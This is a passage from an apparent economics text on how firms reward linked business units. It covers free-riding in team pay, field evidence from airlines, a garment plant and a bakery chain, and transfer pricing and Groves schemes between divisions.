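relative to A's own. For two equal departments, this corresponds to an own-unit weight of w = (1 − m)/(1 + m).

| Effect on the other department | Accounts | Best own-unit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any size above zero | Exact | 0 |
| As large as on its own | Any error | 0 |
| Half as large | Error variance a quarter of s_A² | 0.23 |
| Half as large | Error variance equal to s_A² | 0.43 |
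| None | Any error above zero | 1 |

Here, "half as large" means half the standard deviation. An interior weight is best only when the accounts contain errors and a department affects its neighbour less than itself. The firm-wide reward then includes too much noise from the neighbour's accounts, while the unit-level reward omits the department's effect on its neighbour. Both conditions are presumably common, which may be the best argument for mixed bonuses as a way to improve decisions.

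This calculation finds the weight that makes each judgement as accurate as possible. A firm stuck on a poor peak may gain from some inaccurate judgements, so the best weight for a long search could be higher. The calculation also assumes that the accountants make equally large errors for both departments. If A's own results are harder to measure than the other department's, the best weight falls and can become negative.

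The accounting simulations also covered three mixtures, in which a unit's own results had twice, the same or half the weight of firm performance, at each strength of link and size of error. Links and errors had the same pattern of effects as under the pure firm-wide reward, and these effects grew stronger as the weight on firm performance rose. The results do not identify a best weight, and no single weight is likely to suit every unit. A research department whose designs affect everyone needs less weight on its own results than a regional sales office in the same company.

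## Effort, free-riding and the field evidence on group pay

Managers in the simulations search equally hard under any reward, but when searching takes effort, the size of a manager's share matters. Suppose evaluating a proposal takes effort that a manager values at 1, and a typical proposal would add 20 to the firm's profit. A manager who receives a tenth of the profit would gain 2 and so evaluates the proposal, but one who receives a hundredth would gain only 0.2 and skips it. A firm-wide reward still leads the second manager to favour the right changes, but that manager evaluates fewer proposals.

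### Why equal shares weaken effort

Economists call this free-riding, and the standard analysis is Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, team members decide how hard to work, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and pay can depend only on the team's total output.

Take a team of n people whose output is the sum of their efforts. An effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2, and the team divides its output equally. Person i ends up with

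(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2.

A little more effort adds 1/n per unit to i's share and costs i eᵢ per unit, so i chooses eᵢ = 1/n. But it raises team output by one unit per unit of effort, so everyone would be better off if each person chose eᵢ = 1.

| Team size | Effort per person | Total output | Share of the best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 1 | 27% |
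| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 2% |

The surplus is output minus the cost of effort. Total output stays at 1 however large the team becomes, because the other members cut their work by as much as each new member adds.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the details of Holmstrom's proof that no rule for sharing out everything a team produces can sustain the best level of effort. Suppose everyone works at that level and one person slackens slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε. That person saves about ε in effort, so deterring them requires a pay cut of at least that much. Nobody knows who slackened, so all n members must take the cut. Total pay would then have to fall by about nε or more, but because the team shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls by only ε.

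The proof fails if the team can forfeit some of its output. If ten people each choose an effort of 1, they produce 10 at a cost of 0.5 each. If each receives 0.8 when output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise, anyone who works less saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.8. The members then receive only 8 of the 10 units they produce, and an outside owner could keep the rest. But if nine people do nothing, the tenth has no reason to work either. When output depends partly on luck, the team will also lose its pay in some months when everyone worked hard.

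### Noise and risk

Pay both rewards work and determines who bears the cost of bad luck. These two functions conflict when workers dislike risk, and *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from this conflict.

A standard calculation shows how the conflict weakens group rewards. A worker receives a fixed wage plus β for each unit of measured output, which equals effort plus a random error with variance σ². The worker chooses an effort of β. If r measures the dislike of risk, uncertain pay costs the worker rβ²σ²/2, and the joint gain to worker and firm is

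β − β²/2 − rβ²σ²/2.

This is largest when β = 1/(1 + rσ²). If the firm can measure only the total output of n workers whose errors are independent, the variance is n times as large, and the best rate falls to 1/(1 + nrσ²). With rσ² at 0.25, the best rate is 0.8 when the firm measures each worker's own output, 0.29 when it measures the total of ten workers, and 0.04 for a hundred. These rates assume that an owner makes up any difference between pay and output, so risk weakens effort even where sharing is not a problem. (For a learning agent, the same noise slows learning instead of creating a risk that it dislikes.)

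A team's total output also gives an employer little information about any one worker. Suppose each worker's monthly output has a standard deviation of 1, and one worker starts producing 1 less per month than expected. An employer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 11 months of totals to have an even chance of noticing the drop in a team of four, and 271 months, or more than 22 years, in a team of 100. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, used reasoning similar to a statistical test to show that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output.

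A firm can sometimes use other units' results to remove noise from its measure of a manager's work. If the same recession hits two units, comparing them gives a better picture of each manager's work than looking at either alone. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981), an earlier version of the 1982 article, concluded that competition between workers is valuable only for the information it provides.

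This use of comparison conflicts with the case for a firm-wide reward. Suppose units A and B share a random shock with the same variance as each unit's own noise. Subtracting half of B's result from A's cuts the variance of A's pay by 25%, but it also rewards A for harming B. A would accept a change that lowered its own result by 0.4 if it lowered B's by 1. Comparison is therefore safest between units that face the same conditions but cannot affect each other, such as shops in different towns.

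### The multitask problem

A firm that can measure each person's output could avoid free-riding by rewarding that output. But most jobs also include work that no measure captures, such as helping a colleague, and rewarding one task can draw effort away from another.

A hypothetical shop assistant on a fixed wage is willing to work ten hours and doesn't mind how to divide them between serving customers and helping colleagues. The firm can count customers but can't measure help. The value of the assistant's work is 2√(sh), where s is the hours spent serving and h is the hours spent helping. An even split, which the assistant has no reason to refuse, produces 10. Even a small bonus for each customer gives the assistant a reason to spend all ten hours serving. If colleagues get one of those hours as help, the value is only 6.

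Holmstrom and Milgrom use problems of this kind to explain why a firm may pay fixed wages even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. Their conclusion depends on whether the tasks compete for the same time and attention. If the assistant helps colleagues only when no customers are waiting, a bonus for serving them does little harm.

Andersen's audit partners faced the same conflict over their consulting leads. A firm-wide reward covers both a unit's own work and the help it gives to other units, but it is weaker and noisier for each person. The firm has to choose between that and a stronger reward for the unit's own work alone.

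### A bonus for 35,000 people

Continental Airlines had the worst average on-time ranking of ten large US airlines in 1994. In February 1995, it began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month the airline finished in the top five of the government's ranking. Aviation Week's *Continental* put the first payout at $2.3 million. With about 35,000 people working toward one target, free-riding should have made the bonus almost worthless as an incentive. If one person's extra effort raised the chance of a payout by one in a thousand, that person would gain an average of 6.5 cents a month.

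Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless found that the airline's firm-wide bonus raised performance. The 2000 version of their paper compares airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not.

That comparison matters because Continental made other changes at the same time. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, report that the airline also allowed more time between flights and replaced or rotated the senior manager at every airport. Comparing the two groups of airports removes the effect of these changes only if they helped both groups equally. The groups may also differ if ineligible workers had another employer. Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025), in *What Does Governance Do?*, found that flights sold by a major US airline were less delayed when its own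 employees operated them than when an outside regional partner did.

Some of the best evidence that staff responded to the bonus is that they gamed it. The government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule, so cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14 improves an airline's ranking, while cutting a longer delay to 40 minutes does not. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe used each plane's touchdown time to predict how late it would reach the gate. In the first three years of Continental's bonus, planes with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes had recorded taxi times about 13% shorter than planes with a predicted delay of under ten minutes. Their recorded taxi times were also shorter than those of planes with much longer predicted delays. Part of the difference came from false reporting and part from planes actually reaching the gate sooner.

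A longer gap between flights or a new airport manager should not affect planes near the 15-minute mark more than others. The experience of other airlines also points to the bonus:

| Airline and start of bonus | Months with a payout in the first year | Gaming near 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Continental, 1995 | 10 | Yes |
| TWA, 1996 | 4 | Yes |
| American, 2003 | 0 | No |
| US Airways, 2005 | 0 | No |
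| United, 2009 | 1 | No |

The three later airlines paid a bonus only for finishing first or, in some cases, second, in a ranking that had grown to between 17 and 20 airlines. Neither they nor the airlines without a bonus gamed the ranking. All five bonuses had the same potential free-rider problem, but staff responded only where they had a realistic chance of being paid.

The gaming also shows that a firm-wide reward can distort effort if it is based on a measure that captures only part of what the firm wants. Passengers on a flight that is an hour late gain nothing if ground staff attend first to one that is 15 minutes late. Forbes and her co-authors found no sign that other flights suffered, but they could not rule it out.

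Some employees who received the bonus could not easily affect it. *Working Together*, a chapter of the chief executive's account of Continental's recovery, describes an employee asking why reservations agents should receive a bonus for on-time flights. The chapter's subtitle is "Which Part of This Watch Don't You Think We Need?" A watch illustrates strongly linked work well, but it doesn't explain why a telephone agent would work harder for a bonus tied to on-time flights.

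### Group pay in a garment plant and a bakery chain

A garment plant provides a harder test of free-riding because its workers already had individual incentives. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied the plant as it moved over three years from individual piece rates, which pay workers for the items they each finish, to group piece rates. In a team of seven that shares its earnings equally, each worker keeps only a seventh of the reward for extra work, so the simple formula predicts a sharp fall in effort. Productivity instead rose by 14% on average.

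The earliest teams gained the most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined. Highly productive workers tended to join first, even though many earned less as a result. With average ability held constant, teams whose members differed more in ability were more productive, perhaps because the faster workers taught the slower ones.

The 14% reflects changes in both how the plant paid people and how they worked, so the plant might have gained from teamwork despite weaker incentives. The formula assumes that a team produces exactly what its members would have produced separately, so it omits any gains from working together, which are the usual reason for having a team.

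Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015), in *Team Incentives and Performance*, avoided this difficulty by adding a bonus to work that people already did in teams. They ran a randomized experiment in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and about 1,300 employees. They ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking, and randomly assigned the bonus to one shop in each pair. The bonus ran from April to June 2014 in 97 shops, with the other 96 as controls.

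A shop that reached its monthly sales target earned €100 for its staff to share according to hours worked. Each percentage point above the target added €50, up to a maximum of €300. An average shop sold about €27,000 of goods a month and had about five eligible employees. Once it reached its target, an extra €270 of sales earned each employee about €10.

Sales rose by about 3% relative to the control shops. Customer visits rose by 2.7%, but sales per visit hardly changed. The extra sales generated about €134,000 in operating profit over the three months. The scheme cost about €88,000, including the managers' own bonuses and the one-off expense of introducing it. The chain then extended the bonus to every shop, and the two groups' performance converged.

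This result is consistent with the 1/n formula. Sales staff in the control shops received fixed wages, and the formula predicts more effort from a fifth of a bonus than from no bonus. The experiment doesn't show whether individual bonuses would have worked better. The chain measured sales only by shop, and it relied on employees helping each other, which individual bonuses might have discouraged.

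The strength of the response in different shops tells us more. Staff in larger shops had to share the same bonus among more people, but sales rose at least as much there as in smaller ones. Friebel and colleagues explain how this can happen when people make one another's work more productive. Their measure of total effort is

E = (e₁^ρ + … + eₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Efforts add up when ρ is 1, but when ρ is lower, one person's effort is worth more if others also work hard. With the same cost of effort and equal sharing as before, each person chooses effort n^((1−2ρ)/ρ), while the best level for the team is n^((1−ρ)/ρ).

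| | Chosen effort, n = 4 | Best effort, n = 4 | Chosen effort, n = 8 | Best effort, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Mutual dependence raises the return to everyone's work, which can offset the smaller share, but it doesn't remove free-riding, because each person makes only 1/n of the best effort in both rows. A large team can therefore respond strongly to a bonus and still fall far short of what it could achieve.

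The chain also employed people in "mini-jobs", who could earn up to €450 a month tax-free and did not receive the bonus because it might have made their whole income taxable. They made up around 30% of the staff. The more work they did in a shop, the less the bonus raised its sales, and above a certain level the effect disappeared. If efforts simply added up, some effect should have remained wherever eligible staff still did part of the work. The pattern suggests that a few people without a reason to hurry can hold up the rest, although the chain did not assign mini-jobbers to shops at random.

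Giving each shop's supervisor a stronger incentive had a much smaller effect. In January 2014, the chain had made supervisors' bonuses depend more heavily on sales. Friebel and colleagues estimate that this raised sales by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant, assuming the existing sales trend would otherwise have continued. Counter staff seem to have had more control over sales than their supervisors did.

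### Why people free-ride less than the formula predicts

Free-riding is hard to isolate in teams whose members depend on each other. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity and Group Incentives*, noted that researchers in field studies also cannot directly observe workers' preferences or how effort turns into output. Laboratory experiments can avoid part of this problem by controlling the task.

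*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared three pay schemes for people working independently on a task where each person's contribution was identifiable: equal sharing of the team's earnings, individual piece rates, and a winner-take-all contest. Equal sharing produced the highest team output, even though it should have led to the most free-riding, since no one could make a teammate more productive.

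The extra output came from the less able workers. Freeman and colleagues suggest that these workers would have felt guilty about free-riding on their teammates. Participants nevertheless preferred piece rates, though equal sharing became more popular when the team had to reach a threshold. A laboratory session doesn't show how long such guilt would last in a permanent job. In a real firm, more able workers who dislike sharing could also leave.

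Guilt and disapproval are stronger among people who can see one another work. Knez and Simester attribute Continental's success to the way it organized staff into autonomous groups whose members could monitor each other. A baggage handler may not notice how one slow colleague affects the company's ranking, but can easily see that the colleague is late to the plane.

Monitoring is also subject to free-riding. Someone who presses a colleague to hurry has to have the awkward conversation themselves, but receives only one of about 35,000 bonuses that might follow. If money alone doesn't give people a reason to work harder, it doesn't give them a reason to monitor others either. Monitoring is a more plausible explanation if staff care what their immediate colleagues think of them, and if the bonus led them to expect punctuality from each other.

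Peer pressure had limits in the bakery experiment, where eligible employees failed to get more work out of the mini-jobbers. This need not conflict with the evidence from Continental, because a person may accept pressure from a colleague when both stand to gain but resent it when only the colleague gets the money.

Repeated contact can support effort even without guilt. Suppose all members of the team with equal shares choose an effort of 1, but will fall back to 1/n permanently if output ever drops. Anyone who slackens gains (1 − 1/n)²/2 in that period and loses the same amount in every later period that the team stays together. Members therefore do better to keep working if the team has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each period, regardless of its size.

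The calculation assumes that everyone can detect one person's lapse from total output. This is plausible in a small crew, but not in an airline, where weather can delay hundreds of flights. In the calculation, the whole team also suffers for one person's lapse, whereas people who can see who slacked off can direct their disapproval at that person.

Selection explains part of the garment plant's success, since able workers chose to join the early teams. An employer that introduces group pay throughout a workforce may therefore see smaller gains than the first volunteers produced. Selection cannot explain the bakery result, because headquarters assigned employees to shops and they did not move between them.

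### Linked effort and coupled decisions

These studies show that group rewards can work despite free-riding, but they provide little evidence on how units search for good combinations of decisions.

| Study | Pay compared | How the work is linked |
|---|---|---|
| Knez and Simester | Firm-wide bonus or none | A plane leaves only when several groups have finished |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Group or individual piece rates | Team members produce garments together |
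| Friebel and colleagues | Shop bonus or none | Employees help each other within and between shifts |
| Freeman and colleagues | Equal shares, piece rates or winner takes all | It isn't |

The bakery comes closest to having coupled decisions. Employees on a quiet shift can prepare sandwiches or bake bread so the next shift can concentrate on customers. The best use of the quiet hours depends on how busy the next shift will be. A shop-wide bonus rewards employees for helping the next shift, while a bonus for each shift's own sales would discourage it.

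Friebel and colleagues learned about such help from interviews after the experiment, and the sales data fit their account. The bonus raised sales by 5.5% in large towns and 3.8% in medium-sized ones, but not at all in villages. Its effect was also larger where property was expensive. Shops there probably have sharper rushes and customers who are less willing to queue, so faster service is worth more. But the experiment did not include bonuses for separate shifts, so we cannot tell how much the shop-wide measure contributed beyond the money itself.

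The timing also suggests that staff put in more effort and help, rather than gradually finding better ways to run a shop. The bonus raised sales by 2.9% in April, 3.7% in May and 2.9% in June. If staff had kept finding improvements, the effect should have kept growing. They also had few decisions to experiment with, since the chain controlled prices, products and hiring centrally, and nearly all shops had to keep the opening hours of the supermarkets that housed them.

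Bushman, Indjejikian and Smith's 1995 study of bonuses is closer to the simulations because it concerns business-unit managers. It combined a theoretical model with pay data. A small extension of the risk calculation shows why closer links between units would favour wider measures. If manager A's effort raises A's own result by 1 and B's by h, and the two results are equally noisy and independent, the least risky way to provide a given incentive is to give B's result h times the weight of A's. When h is 0.5, this corresponds to an own-unit weight of one third.

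The data show which measures firms choose, not whether those measures improve performance. Firms might use wider measures because they lead managers to make better decisions for the firm as a whole. They might also use them because accountants cannot separate the results of closely linked units. In that case, the same pattern would appear even if wider measures did not improve decisions.

More recent German evidence has the same limitation. Gerten (2023), in *Technology and Performance Pay in Organizations*, used data on more than 700 establishments and found that equipping non-managers with laptops, smartphones and similar devices increased the use of team and company-wide performance pay for them. It had no such effect on managers' pay. Gerten argues that the technology makes workers more dependent on one another, which would give firms a reason to reward joint results. But the link to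 interdependence comes from theory, and the devices could also make collective pay more attractive by making team results cheaper to measure.

A direct test of the simulations would need several groups of linked departments that already work in the same way. The firm would randomly assign unit-level rewards to some groups and firm-wide rewards to others, with similar amounts of money at stake. It would record which changes the departments proposed and kept, and how those changes affected other departments' results. A three-month trial could reveal a difference in effort or early improvement, but would probably be too short to show whether departments with unit-level rewards eventually find better combinations of decisions.

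## Profit centres and transfer prices

Many large firms keep unit-level rewards but try to correct them by changing what counts as a unit's own result. They run each division as a profit centre, recording its revenue and costs separately, and senior managers judge it on the difference. Charles Schwab's separate online unit was a profit centre. A division's profit is harder to measure when divisions supply each other, because the customer pays only the last of them. If an engine plant gave its engines to a car division for nothing, the plant would lose money on every engine and the car division's profit would look too high. The firm therefore sets a transfer price, which the receiving division pays for each item.

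The transfer payment cancels out in the firm's accounts, but it still affects total profit because managers base their decisions on it. If the transfer price is t and one more item costs the firm c to make, a division that orders another item gives the supplying division a gain of t − c. The ordering division's unit-level reward does not include this gain.

### Two markups on one product

Suppose an upstream division makes a component for 20, and a downstream division turns it into a finished product at no further cost. Customers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. A single manager in charge of both divisions would maximize

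(100 − Q − 20) × Q,

by selling 40 units at 60 each, and the firm would earn 1,600.

Suppose the upstream division chooses the transfer price that maximizes its own profit. The downstream division pays t for each component and does best by selling (100 − t)/2 units, so the upstream division earns (t − 20)(100 − t)/2, which is largest when t is 60. The downstream division then charges customers 80 and sells 20 units. The upstream division earns 800 and the downstream division 400, for a total of 1,200.

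Economists call this double marginalization, because each division adds its own markup. Both managers have calculated correctly. Once the downstream division is selling 20 units, another sale would add about 60 to its revenue, allowing for the lower price on the other units. The extra unit would cost the firm only 20, but it would cost the division 60, so the division does not expand its sales.

| Transfer price | Units sold | Upstream profit | Downstream profit | Total profit |
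|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | −450 | 2,025 | 1,575 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 30 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 10 | 600 | 100 | 700 |

The firm's total profit falls short of its maximum by (t − 20)²/4, so a small markup does little harm, but doubling the markup quadruples the loss. Rewarding both managers on total profit would also remove the loss, but it would weaken incentives for each division's own work.

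### Pricing at marginal cost

The classic solution comes from Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarizes it as charging the market price for the product or, if there is none, its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In the example, marginal cost is 20. At that price, the downstream division sells 40 units and total profit returns to 1,600. The downstream division's profit then equals the firm's, so its manager judges every change in sales correctly.

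A transfer price below marginal cost would fail for a different reason. LibreTexts' *Transfer Pricing* explains that a supplier that chose its own output would cut production, because it would save more in costs than it lost in revenue. At a price of 10, the upstream division would prefer to supply nothing.

Marginal cost includes the revenue from any outside sale the firm gives up. Suppose the upstream division could make only 100 components and sell any number of them elsewhere at 50. Each component it sent downstream would cost the firm 50, so the right transfer price would be 50 and the downstream division should take 25. At a transfer price of 20 it would take 40, and the firm would earn 225 less.

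Under this rule, the supplier in the original example earns nothing however many components it makes, so its profit no longer shows how well its manager is performing. The manager also has a reason to exaggerate costs, since reporting 60 instead of 20 would raise the division's profit from nothing to 800 and bring back the double markup. Baldenius (2009), in *Internal Pricing*, notes that headquarters usually lacks the information to work out marginal cost for each product. The supplying division often sets or influences the cost standard, and a division with many products can find ways to shift overheads between them.

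Even with honest reports, the upstream division would have little reason to invest. Suppose new equipment would cut its unit cost from 20 to 10, raising the firm's best possible profit from 1,600 to 2,025. The transfer price would fall with the cost, so the division would pay for the equipment and get nothing back. It would therefore refuse to buy the equipment even for 40.

A fixed markup of 10 above actual cost would change that decision. With the equipment, sales would rise from 35 to 40 units and the upstream division's earnings from 350 to 400. The firm would earn 2,000 before paying for the equipment, compared with 1,600 under pure marginal-cost pricing without it. Baldenius describes work by Sahay showing that, when the supplier's investment matters, some fixed markup is always better than none. A percentage markup would discourage the investment. At 50%, the new equipment would reduce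 the upstream division's earnings from 350 to 212.50, because the markup on each unit shrinks as its cost falls.

A transfer price also corrects only those effects that depend on how much one division buys from another. Sony's electronics division could have paid the company's record label for each song, but those payments would not have covered record sales lost because the division changed the design of its players. A firm needs a broader charge to cover such effects.

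### Paying divisions for their effects on one another

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a firm's semi-autonomous units to report accurately to its head and make the best decisions for the whole firm. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) addressed the same problem in firms whose headquarters coordinates decisions such as pricing, research spending and the allocation of funds.

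Under a Groves scheme, each division reports what it would earn under every possible decision. Headquarters chooses the decision with the highest reported total and gives each division a score:

score = its own actual profit + the profits the other divisions reported for that decision − a fixed amount

The fixed amount can't depend on the division's own report. The difference reward in machine learning uses the same idea of making a unit's reward reflect its effects on others.

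In the component example, suppose the fixed amount is zero and leave out transfer payments. The upstream division reports its cost, the downstream division reports its revenue at each quantity, and headquarters chooses the quantity. If both report truthfully, headquarters chooses 40 units, and the upstream division's score is the downstream division's reported revenue of 2,400 minus its own cost of 800, or 1,600. If the upstream division instead claims a unit cost of 60, headquarters chooses 20 units and the score falls to 1,200. Under a transfer price set at reported cost, the same false report would earn the upstream division 800.

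Under the Groves scheme, the upstream division does best by reporting honestly, whatever the downstream division reports. Sharing total profit lacks this property. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, if managers don't mind effort, profit sharing makes honesty each manager's best choice only when the others are honest too. Suppose the downstream division exaggerates demand and reports P = 120 − Q. If the upstream division reports its cost honestly, headquarters will choose 50 units, ten too many. An upstream manager paid on total profit could correct this by claiming a cost of 40. Under the Groves scheme, the same claim would lower the upstream score from 2,500 to 2,400, because the score is calculated from the reported demand.

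In the same example, the downstream division loses 100 by exaggerating, because its score falls from 1,600 to 1,500, but the upstream division gains 900. Two managers who trade favours could therefore both do better by exaggerating. The scores also add up to 3,200 when the firm earns only 1,600, so the firm would have to subtract fixed amounts from the scores or pay managers only a small share of them.

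The scheme requires much more information than a transfer price does, because headquarters must receive a full schedule from each division and find the best decision itself. In the component example, each schedule is a single cost or demand curve. In a fully connected landscape, it would have to cover every combination of decisions, and managers who search by trying one change at a time don't know the results of most combinations. The scheme gives them a reason to report the results they know but doesn't help them discover the rest.

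Critics also questioned whether such models gave managers a reason to lie. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, pointed out that if managers don't care how a resource is allocated, headquarters can ask them where it would be most productive. In their solution, headquarters announces a schedule of transfer prices and each division picks one, which determines how much of the resource it gets. The manager receives a fixed sum minus the cost of that amount at the chosen price. This brings back transfer prices, and the division's choice among them reveals information.

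### Negotiated prices

Firms can instead let the two managers negotiate a price. If both know the cost and the demand in the component example, they should agree to trade 40 units, since any other quantity would leave less profit to share. With equal bargaining strength, they would settle on a price of 40, and each division would earn 800. They would have to fix the quantity as well as the price, because at a price of 40 the downstream division would choose to buy only 30 units.

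However, negotiation weakens the incentive to invest, because the division that pays for an improvement has to share the gain. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The table compares two improvements that would each raise the firm's maximum profit by 425. One cuts the upstream division's unit cost by 10, and the other raises the price customers would pay for any quantity by 10.

| How the firm sets the price | Upstream division's gain from cutting cost | Downstream division's gain from raising demand |
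|---|---|---|
| At true marginal cost | 0 | 425 |
| Upstream division chooses it | 212.50 | 106.25 |
| Equal bargaining | 212.50 | 212.50 |

Under equal bargaining, either division would turn down an improvement that cost it 300, although the firm would gain 125. The downstream division does worst when the upstream division chooses the price, because the upstream division responds to the higher demand by raising its price from 60 to 65.

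Baldenius shows that, with linear demand like this and similar investment costs, negotiation works better than prices based on the supplier's cost reports as long as each division gets between a quarter and three quarters of the gains. But when the supplier has little room to exaggerate its costs, *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* finds that cost-based prices are better, because they leave the buyer most of the profit and so encourage it to invest.

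These results assume that each manager knows the other's costs and revenues. As Baldenius observes, if the divisions have this information, it is hard to explain why headquarters does not. When managers lack it, sellers ask for more than the least they would accept, buyers offer less than the most they would pay, and some worthwhile trades fail. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Both managers submit sealed bids, and they trade at the midpoint of the two if the buyer's bid is higher. In the standard equilibrium, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. They therefore trade in 28% of cases, although trade would be worthwhile in 50%, and obtain about 84% of the available gains.

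Weaker divisional incentives can reduce this loss. In *Ownership, incentives, and the hold-up problem*, Baldenius assumes that managers also benefit privately from completing a deal, for example through better career prospects. A manager who values this benefit at 1 and receives 10% of divisional profit would give up to 10 of that profit to secure the deal. If the manager's share fell to 5%, they would give up to 20. Managers with weaker profit incentives therefore bid more cautiously, and more deals go through even though neither manager shares in the other's profit.

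There is some evidence that internal bargaining is costly in practice. *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination* found that profit-centre managers haggled over price adjustments and that renegotiation cost more inside firms than in comparable external markets. It also treats the ability to impose policies from above as an advantage of internal markets, so it doesn't imply that firms should buy everything from outside suppliers.

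Failed negotiations can also lead a division to buy from an outside supplier even when this lowers the firm's profit, as Clara Chen explains in an interview in Journal of Accountancy's *Figuring out transfer pricing* (2017). Chen and three colleagues surveyed 210 divisional managers in China. They predicted how much freedom over transfer prices would suit each firm, using factors such as how far its divisions depended on each other and how much weight it gave to firm-wide performance. Managers rated pricing as less effective where they had more or less freedom than predicted. But managers who disliked their firm's policy may have rated it poorly for that reason alone.

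### Market prices and the managers who use them

*External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) cites surveys in which between 30% and 45% of firms base transfer prices on market prices. This practice agrees with Hirshleifer's rule when many suppliers sell the same component. But firms often make their own components because nobody else sells them. The upstream division then has power over the outside price, which usually exceeds marginal cost, so basing the transfer price on it brings back the double markup.

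Firms often charge internal buyers less than the market price. Suppose the upstream division can make only 45 components, and outside customers buy 100 − p of them at a price of p. If the downstream division pays the same price, the upstream division sells all 45 at a price of 70, with 30 going to outside customers and 15 to the downstream division. The last component sold outside adds only 40 to the firm's revenue, but another one sent downstream would add 70. An internal discount of 29% would shift components to the downstream division until it and the outside customers each received 22.5. The firm's total revenue would rise from 3,375 to 3,487.50.

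Baldenius and Reichelstein prove that a suitable discount always helps when capacity is short in this way. When capacity is plentiful, a discount could help or hurt the firm, because the upstream division may respond by raising the outside price. In the same example without a capacity limit, a 25% discount would lead the division to raise its outside price from 60 to about 64. The firm would still gain, but in other cases the lost outside sales could outweigh the extra internal trade.

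According to Baldenius and Reichelstein, Robert Eccles interviewed more than 100 divisional and financial managers for his 1985 field study and found internal discounts of 5% to 40%, with apparently higher ones for proprietary parts such as microelectronics. The managers' greatest concern about market-based prices was that the final product would become uncompetitive if the selling division sought its usual margin. One manager at a chemical company complained that the upstream division was avoiding more outside business because extra sales would lower the market price and therefore the transfer price.

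These complaints closely match what the theory predicts, though a buying division has an interest in saying that its supplier charges too much. The interviews don't measure how much profit the firms lost.

### Shared functions and divisional rewards

A transfer price works best for something that one division makes and another buys. It is harder to use when a firm wants several divisions to adopt a common design or share a sales force. *Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) models a firm with two products, each with its own marketing manager. A single manufacturing manager can standardize production, which saves an amount k but reduces the products' revenues by Δ₁ and Δ₂ because they suit their markets less well.

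If the manufacturing manager receives a share α of cost savings and a share γ of revenues, this manager standardizes when

αk > γ(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

If the manager received 20% of cost savings and 10% of revenue, and standardizing reduced revenue by 10, the manager would standardize whenever the saving exceeded 5, but the firm would lose whenever the saving was between 5 and 10. Equal shares would correct the decision, but they would expose the manager to swings in revenue that have nothing to do with manufacturing. The best contract in the model therefore gives the manager some share of revenue and a weaker reward for cutting costs, and still leads to too much standardization.

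If only the marketing managers know how much revenue their products would lose from standardization, a manager paid only on revenue will exaggerate the loss to prevent it. Suppose each product's loss is equally likely to be 2 or 8, and the manufacturing manager receives half as large a share of revenues as of cost savings. In the model, marketing managers will then report honestly only if their share of their own product's cost savings is at least 80% of their share of its revenue. To get honest reports, the firm has to weaken the incentive to sell.

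Dessein and colleagues also consider giving each product's manager a veto over changes. The firm can then keep strong, narrow incentives, but it gets only the changes that harm neither product. A manager would veto a change that saved the firm 10 but cost their product 3. In their model, central control suits activities whose results are hard to measure, such as research or human resources, because strong incentives would not work well there anyway.

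After AOL and Time Warner merged, the company hoped to sell advertising packages across all its media, but the divisions' advertising executives resisted because they thought they could get better deals alone than from their share of joint sales. In the late 1980s, Jacobs Suchard, a European coffee and confectionery company, planned to concentrate production in six main plants instead of nineteen. This took manufacturing away from the country managers and led to conflict over the plants' decisions. The company also appointed sponsors for five major brands, but they could only suggest common packaging or products, and country managers appear to have ignored many of the suggestions. Dessein and colleagues do not claim to know whether either change was a good decision.

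They also cite a McKinsey study in which about 70% of mergers fell short of their expected revenue gains, while 35% fell short of their expected cost savings. They suggest that revenue gains require many separate judgements about when to cooperate, while cost savings often depend on a few large decisions. Companies may also find extra revenue harder to forecast, so the figures are only weak evidence that divisional rewards caused the failures.

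### Why division managers exaggerate

Divisional rewards can distort communication even when no goods change hands. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model two divisions that each make one decision, such as the design of a product for their own region. Division 1's profit, measured from its highest possible level, is

π₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

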